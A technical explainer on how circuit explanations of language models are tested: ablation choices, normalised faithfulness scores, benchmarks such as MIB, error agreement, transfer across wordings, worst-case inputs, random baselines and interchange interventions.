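Zero ablation is simple but hard to defend. If a head's output is always close to 10, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the output removes the constant along with any information about the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes what varies. If every reference prompt contains three unrelated names, it removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that the next word should be a name. Its drawback is that the average may be a value the head never produces.

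Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's actual output on another prompt. Many researchers choose a prompt that differs from the original only in the words that matter to the task, a version often called counterfactual ablation. This requires a suitable partner for every prompt, which is easy to find for sentences about Mary and John but may be impossible to find for more general behaviour.

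In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that all these methods mix two kinds of damage. Deletion, the kind the tester wants to measure, is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from inserting misleading information, such as the name from a different sentence. Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a part's output with the constant that does the least harm on average.

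Suppose a neuron's activation is added directly to the output, and is 2 on three prompts and 10 on a fourth. Zero ablation gives an average error of 4. Replacing the activation with its mean, 4, gives an average error of 3, as does resampling at random from the four prompts. The best constant is 2, which is wrong only on the fourth prompt and gives an average error of 2.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant, which is what optimal ablation uses. Resampling at random amounts to drawing a constant from a list, so its average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. By Li and Janson's argument, most of the damage measured with the other methods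 was spoofing.

The argument is convincing for measuring how important a single part is. But using optimal ablation to judge a whole circuit could overstate what the circuit does, because the tester fits the constants to make the altered network perform well. If one answer is very common, the constants could push the output towards it, and the circuit would get credit for their effect.

### Nodes, edges and outputs

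The tester must also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for every later component, whereas ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Suppose a circuit includes heads A, B and C, and its author claims that A influences C only through B. An edge test checks this claim by ablating the direct connection from A to C, which a node test leaves intact because all three heads are in the circuit.

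Testing edges is finer-grained than testing whole components, but involves many more parts. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, with roughly 32,000 edges between them. Testing each path from input to output separately is finer still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The last choice is how to compare outputs. The logit difference isolates the decision between two answers and ignores everything else. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 10%, while the circuit gives them 30% and 5%. Both make "Mary" six times as probable as "John", so the logit difference is identical. If the tester only checks which of the two names comes out ahead, the circuit agrees with the model again. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution:

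$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the circuit's. If we group all the other tokens together, with 30% from the model and 65% from the circuit, the divergence is about 0.25, and it would be 0 for a perfect match. KL divergence is the better choice for a claim about everything the model predicts at that position. The logit difference is better for a claim about how it chooses between the names, because a circuit for that choice need not explain why the model sometimes continues with "the".

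### The normalised score

A raw logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing what the network would score with no circuit at all. Many researchers therefore use a normalised score:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every part ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the model.

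In the IOI case, the model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 3.10. If the empty circuit's were 0.20, $F$ would be 2.90 / 3.36, or 0.86. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07 without the two negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit. $F$ would then be 3.87 / 3.36, or 1.15. This is a worse match than a score of 1, because the smaller circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. $F$ can also be negative, if the circuit does worse than the empty one.

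In practice, scores can be much further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a small language model, on one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence, and only 0.07 for a circuit in a larger model, Gemma, on another kind. $F$ also becomes unstable when the model scores only slightly higher than the empty circuit. If the model scores 0.30, the empty circuit 0.20 and the circuit 0.50, then $F$ is 3, although the circuit scores only 0.20 more than the model.

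Khadka uses a version based on KL divergence, $f = 1 - \mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge cut. Because KL divergence is never negative, $f$ cannot exceed 1, and exaggerating the behaviour does not improve a circuit's score. Khadka also ran two controls on circuits for seven behaviours. Ablating the circuit in the full model made the behaviour collapse, and random edge sets of the same size did not reproduce it.

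### The same circuit under different tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested published circuits in different ways. They list six choices a tester makes. The first three are the size of the parts, whether to replace nodes or edges, and the replacement value. The tester also chooses whether to ablate a part at every token position or only at some, whether to start from the original prompt and damage the computation or start from an altered prompt and restore it, and whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

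For the IOI circuit, the percentage of the logit difference recovered ranged from below 0 to above 100 depending on these choices. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, which best fits the description, the median recovery was well over 100%.

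The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. Scores also vary widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

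Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a circuit that completes Python documentation and in one that recalls which sport an athlete plays. The sports result arises partly because resampling brings in information about an athlete from a different sport. A network with every part resampled therefore always gets the answer wrong, while one with every part set to its mean is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing at random among three sports.

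The problem remains in 2026. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses $F$ to score four IOI circuits under three kinds of ablation. One is the hand-found circuit, and the other three come from automated methods. ACDC removes edges one by one and restores those whose removal changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect. Edge Pruning trains a mask that selects edges.

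| IOI circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest under resampling. So the choice of ablation affects which circuit looks best, as well as the size of the score. (None of these scores reveals that the circuits miss many of the model's errors.)

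Researchers have not settled on a single method. Li and Janson favour optimal ablation, while the main benchmark for circuits uses counterfactual ablation and the logit difference. Khadka measures KL divergence, and other work from 2026 still compares the same circuits under several ablations. Miller and colleagues doubt that one method could be right for every purpose, because the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation is appropriate if it only has to pick the right name. They recommend testing a circuit in the form its author gave it, so that a claim about edges is tested on edges. It also seems sensible to run more than one ablation, and to trust a circuit more if its score barely changes between them.

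### A small rise in loss

Some explanations cover everything a model does, so there is no pair of answers to compare. A common measure for these is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Small changes in loss can be misleading.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the interpretability company Goodfire split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into components. One of its tests leaves the components that matter on a given input unchanged and scales the others down by random amounts. This had what sounds like a minor effect, raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.84 (about 5%) and lowering the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.8%.

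The rise in loss can also be expressed as pretraining compute recovered, which is the percentage of its total training compute that the original model had used when its loss was as high as the explanation's. The decomposed model's loss of 2.84 corresponds to 26.9%, so it predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a quarter of its training.

The two scales differ so much because a model makes most of its progress early in training, and the last small reductions in loss take a great deal of compute. With every component switched on and only the small remainder that the decomposition doesn't explain left out, the loss was 2.72. That rise of 0.01 lowers the figure to 82.4%. When only the components that mattered were kept and the rest were removed completely, the loss was 2.94 and the figure was 11.8%. Ablations chosen to do as much harm as possible did far more damage.

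Few researchers report this measure. Goodfire found one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%. The 27% recovered across a whole model is higher, but the two results are hard to compare because the models are very different and the percentage depends on the shape of the training curve. If a model trains long after its loss has flattened, even a tiny rise in loss will match a much earlier point in training. The measure is most useful for comparing explanations of the same model.

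### Networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so a poor score could mean that the proposed circuit is wrong or that the test is flawed. Researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights.

Miller and colleagues used one such network, which outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt of a given length. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits by resampling but judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit, and had concluded that three search methods fell short.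 When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the standard and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly. The correct circuit therefore depends on the ablation, even when the network's program is known.

Compiled networks are also unlike trained ones, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 small transformers trained to follow known circuits, plus one that performs a simplified version of the IOI task. Training continues until swapping in a value from another input always has the effect the circuit predicts and changing parts outside the circuit doesn't affect the output.

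### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual versions, so everyone makes the same replacements. A method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards, and the benchmark combines their normalised scores in two ways:

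$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\, dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that perform the task strongly, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits are from matching the model, and 0 is best. If $F$ were 0.5 for every circuit up to half the network and 1.5 for every larger one, CPR would be a healthy-looking 1.0, but CMD would be 0.5. For judging an explanation, CMD is the one that matters.

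EAP-IG did best overall in the original tests. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, its circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better, was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen edges. On the harder science questions, the best CMD was 0.18, for Llama. Methods that selected whole heads and MLP blocks did worse on most tasks, because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the submissions that followed. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Its method reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, where an older method did better, with 0.09. Another team averaged the results of four methods and raised CPR on the same IOI task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. This is an improvement only if the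 goal is to find components that promote the right answer, because an average $F$ of 2.43 means that the circuits greatly exaggerate the behaviour.

The benchmark also includes a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform the IOI task with a known circuit, an idea they took from *InterpBench*. A method's score on this network is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method, a variant of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by ablating edges one at a time, scored only 0.28, although the same approach had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and point out that ablating edges singly may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. Either way, a method that reproduces behaviour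 well in one network can be poor at finding the true edges in another.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers $F$. The objection has some force for small circuits, which may include the opposing components but not all the components they oppose. But such a circuit does behave differently from the model, and CMD measures that difference.

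CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read. Circuits that keep more than half the edges account for half of the score, while those that keep less than 1% account for a hundredth. If all of a method's circuits below 1% recovered nothing, its CMD would rise by only about 0.01. It is therefore better to look at $F$ at the size of the proposed explanation. Even then $F$ can mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that it sometimes gives a better score to the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well.

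## How a circuit can score well and still be wrong

When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, it chose the wrong name on only 884. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of those prompts without reproducing any of its mistakes, and missing them would barely lower the circuit's average score.

### Errors the circuit doesn't reproduce

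Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement in two parts. Correct agreement is how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model on prompts the model gets right, and error agreement is the same measure on prompts the model gets wrong. To count towards error agreement, the circuit must give the same wrong answer as the model, so a right answer lowers the score.

Under mean ablation, the four IOI circuits tested gave the right name on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 small got right, but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit's normalised score of 0.956 looks nearly perfect, yet it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Since there are only two names to choose from, it gave the right name on the other 84.8%. The circuit is therefore a better description of a way to do the task than of what GPT-2 small does.

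The searches that produced the three automated circuits were all designed to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes, so the search objective doesn't obviously explain why the circuits agree with the model less often when it is wrong. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain it either. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the prompts used in the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges still had 80.3% correct agreement and only 54.4% error agreement. Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%.

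Near-ties are another possible explanation. When a model answers wrongly, its top two answers may have been nearly tied, so that a slight difference between circuit and model is enough to flip the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly by nearly the same margin (the difference between its top two logits). For the hand-found IOI circuit, this narrowed the gap between correct and error agreement only from 84.3 to 80.1 percentage points. For EAP-IG, the gap narrowed from 57.4 to 39.5 points. On some science questions it disappeared. One circuit in Llama had 80.0% correct agreement overall but only 46.7% on the matched prompts, below its error agreement of 54.9%. Near-ties can therefore explain the whole gap on some tasks, but little of it for the hand-found IOI circuit.

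To find what that circuit was missing, the researchers searched for extra attention heads, each at a particular token position, that would raise error agreement without lowering correct agreement much. They selected 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement to only 17–41%, and biasing the original circuit's output towards the repeated name raised it to 20%.

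Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but the model says "Courtney". The added heads had let the circuit reproduce such errors on 137 prompts. When the researchers replaced what these heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack", the right name returned on 107 of them. Much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. The original algorithm (find the names, discard the repeated one) has no step in which the object affects who receives it.

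### Preferring the worse of two circuits

Researchers also use scores to choose between circuits, and the choice can be wrong. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal size, so that neither circuit could score better by keeping more of the network. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then used 100 other prompts to measure how often it gave the model's answer. For greater-than, one of their four language tasks, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and they measured how often the circuit gave a valid year.

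Four automated methods produced the candidates: ACDC, EAP-IG, its simpler predecessor EAP, and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the circuit with the better score did worse on the second measure. Brackets show the average loss in percentage points.

| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
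| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Most of these losses are small. Each of the 100 test prompts had three replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Many of the misranked pairs must be close to ties. Most of the serious cases occur under zero ablation. In a separate experiment with randomly edited circuits, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs on the greater-than task, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 points worse.

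Some disagreement between KL divergence and answer matching is also reasonable, because they measure different things. Suppose the model gives two names 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of less than 0.001 but the wrong answer. One that gives them 90% and 10% has the right answer but a divergence of about 0.49. It isn't obvious that the second is the better explanation. But switching to another score doesn't solve the problem. Across the four methods, resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

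Geng and colleagues attribute this problem to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals from outside the circuit, so the parts inside it receive unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$, where $t$ comes from a part outside it that always outputs 5. In the intact network, the neuron gives 2 when $x$ is 7 and 0 when $x$ is 4. Zero ablation sets $t$ to 0, so the neuron gives 7 and 4 instead and no longer switches off when $x$ is 4. A rival circuit with a cruder neuron that doesn't use $t$ may score higher, even though the first neuron contributes more to the intact network's output.

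To test this account, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score misranked on two sets of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the excluded connections to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

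This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, though somewhat weaker than 96 out of 100 sounds. With 50 attempts per pair, a few successes may be luck, and restored signals can give a circuit information that it would not have computed itself. The measure used to decide which circuit is better is also limited, because it too relies on resampling. It counts how often a circuit gives the model's answers when values from other prompts replace everything outside it. Known circuits in the InterpBench networks scored at least 97.3% on this measure, but the published docstring circuit scored only 34%. The experiment shows that the circuit with the higher score can behave worse under resampling, but it can't show which circuit has the right mechanism.

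### Circuits found on one wording

Researchers often find a circuit using a handful of sentence templates and then describe it as the circuit for the task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits transfer to other versions of the same task. They used 32 versions of four tasks, varying the syntax, the complexity or the kind of content, and ran each version's circuit on related versions. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

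In one of the tasks, the prompt lists which item is in which box, and the model has to name the item in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Testing the circuit only on the first item would have missed this failure.

Using varied prompts in the search can hide the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box questions, and a circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on addition. But a search on an even mixture of the two returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the specialised circuits. About 15% of its edges belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 28% to both. Nobody could tell from the scores alone that the circuit combined two mechanisms.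 Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges seem to matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This method separated the versions in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, but was less informative in subtler cases.

Other researchers have compared the circuits' edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates for the same task trigger different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied models that rate text, renaming the field labels in the prompt lowered edge overlap by 10 to 25 percentage points more than rewording the instructions did. In the worst case, two circuits for the same task overlapped about as little as circuits for different rating tasks.

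Two circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found on prompts with tokens of different frequencies, and the transfer efficiency between them was 0.81 to 0.99. As a control, it used networks trained to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Transfer efficiency was 0.999 between samples that used the same route and −0.06 between samples that used different routes. So running a circuit on the other circuit's prompts is a better test of whether the two share a mechanism than counting the edges they have in common.

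Some circuits do still work when the prompts are changed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects. It scored 83% on the original template and 81% to 88% on all the altered ones except one with an adverb before the verb. *RESCUE* (2026) looked for circuits that cause reasoning errors, then ablated the same circuits on rephrased questions without searching again. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15.0 points in Qwen3-8B and 46.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

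A simplified model can fail in the same way as a circuit. Suppose a network tracks how deeply brackets are nested, and its training text never goes deeper than four levels. A simplified version that can represent only four levels will match the network on that text and fail at the fifth. Holding out a random tenth of the prompts for testing wouldn't expose the failure, because those prompts stop at four levels too. The tester needs a different kind of prompt from those used to find the simplified version. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that explanations that fit the available data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data.

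### Worst-case inputs

Even within one template, a circuit can score well on average and still fail badly on some inputs. For each of three circuits, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on every combination of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, one million in all.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
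|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of a token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean a probability of about one in 2.3 million.

The worst IOI prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guessed that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. This fits the later finding that the object affects the model's errors. The prompts used only eight objects, so other objects may be worse.

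For docstrings, seven of the ten worst cases had the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the original prompt. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

These figures come from a harsher test than usual, because the replacement prompt could differ in its object and place as well as its names. Some of the divergence therefore comes from misleading replacements. Still, the worst cases gave the researchers specific things to investigate that an average would not have revealed.

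A tester can look for bad cases with few prompts. If the tester draws 59 at random, the chance that all their results fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the worst result in the sample is at least as bad as the true 95th percentile. The worst result may be much worse than that percentile. Using the sample's 96th percentile instead of its maximum gives a closer bound but requires 1,282 prompts.

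### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score of 0.8 means little if most circuits of that size would get it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares a proposed circuit with random ones, built by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until they have enough edges. Its sufficiency test checks whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits and the usual 5% significance level, the proposed circuit must beat at least 96 of them to pass.

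The test is harder to pass when the random circuits have more edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. For the docstring circuit and an induction circuit (which continues a repeated sequence), the figure was 30%. Those two circuits come from much smaller models, where a random circuit is more likely to contain the whole proposed circuit.

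Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should reveal nothing about the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges.

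Two circuits that Tracr compiled into networks passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or half of the greater-than circuit's, has little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that always scored 0.001 higher than the model would fail, while one that often scored far higher and equally often far lower would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it only means the test found no significant difference. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

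In their last test, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit from the model and compared the damage with that from removing a random circuit. Removing each of the four circuits from trained networks did more damage than removing random sets of edges from outside it. But when they replaced the removed values with values from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing just the circuit for IOI and greater-than. They concluded that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

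Tests of many edges also need a correction for chance. At the 5% significance level, testing 1,000 edges would produce about 50 false alarms on average, even if every edge were the same as the random ones. Shi and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of edges, which gives 0.005% for 1,000 edges.

### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures because they had tested many small regions without correcting for chance.

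The remedy it proposes is to run the same method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $T$ is the score of the resulting explanation, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 randomised copies score at least as high as the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. A value below 0.05 requires at least 20 copies.

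The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in the word itself, and it survives a pass through random layers. A probe can use that information to beat guessing even if the network is untrained, so the comparison with randomised copies is needed to show what training added.

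For circuits, the choice of score needs more care. A randomised network hardly prefers one name to the other, which makes the normalised score unstable. Almost any circuit would match such a network closely on KL divergence, because there is little behaviour to lose. Randomising only a few layers, or using a partly trained copy, may be more informative. The paper calls this kind of test "a low bar", and passing it doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

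### A checklist for circuit scores

1. Report agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, with the number of each. If there is a gap, check whether it remains when the margins are similar.
2. Use at least two kinds of ablation. If two circuits swap places or score nearly the same, don't claim that one is better.
3. Run the circuit, without changing it, on other wordings and on harder prompts than the search used.
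4. Give a high percentile of the error as well as the average, and read the worst prompts.
5. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, and see how many of its edges can go.
6. Repeat the whole search on randomised copies of the network, using a score that still means something there.

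## Testing a claimed algorithm by swapping internal values

A circuit test can show that certain parts are enough for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. Suppose a network returns $a + b + c$ in two steps, and two researchers agree on which neurons matter. One thinks a particular neuron holds $a + b$, and the other thinks it holds $b + c$. They have named the same circuit, so their ablation scores will be identical. To find out who is right, they can replace the neuron's value with its value from another input and check whether the new output matches either researcher's prediction.

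### One swap, worked through

The first researcher's algorithm computes $s = a + b$ and then $y = s + c$. On the base input (1, 2, 3), $s$ is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 7), $s$ is 9 and the output is 16. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but sets $s$ to 9, its value on the source input, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. They record the neuron's activation on (4, 5, 7), run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value and let the rest of the network run. The final output depends on what the neuron represents.

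| Content of the neuron | Base value | Source value | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| $a + b + c$ | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Something later steps ignore | any | any | 6 |

One pair of inputs can mislead. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the first two rows would both give 12. Researchers therefore run many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's:

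$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{(b,s)}\left[N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{v \leftarrow v(s)}(b)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $h$ the internal state that supposedly holds the variable $v$, $b$ the base input and $s$ the source input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a graded measure of faithfulness. Its baseline can be high. If the algorithm's answer changes on only 10% of the base-source pairs, a neuron that has no effect on the output will score 90%.

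Middling scores are hard to interpret because the average doesn't show where the claim fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false with equal probability. They looked for a place in the model that held the final answer, and one early candidate had an IIA of about 0.78. To find out why, they linked two inputs whenever swapping between them worked in both directions, and looked for densely linked groups. In one group $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was almost always false, which makes the answer the same as $o_3$.

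The candidate probably held $o_3$ rather than the answer. A state that held only $o_3$ would score about 0.81 on random pairs, close to the measured figure, because it would fail on the 1/2 × 3/8 of pairs where $o_3$ is false in the source and the two inputs differ on $o_1 \wedge o_2$. When Li and colleagues added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the algorithm as a separate variable, they found a near-perfect match for it elsewhere in the network.

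### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these swaps. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with developing the foundations of this kind of analysis in 2021 and 2022, building on earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and running the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

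$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $L$ is the low-level system (the network), $H$ is the high-level one (the algorithm), $i$ is an intervention on $L$, $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates interventions.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A constructive abstraction locates them by giving each variable its own group of neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, an algorithm checks whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$, whether $x_3$ equals $x_4$, and whether those two results agree. In the network, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Their values are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they represent the first check. Another pair represents the second. The next layer has four neurons that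 don't correspond to anything in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction may leave out detail.

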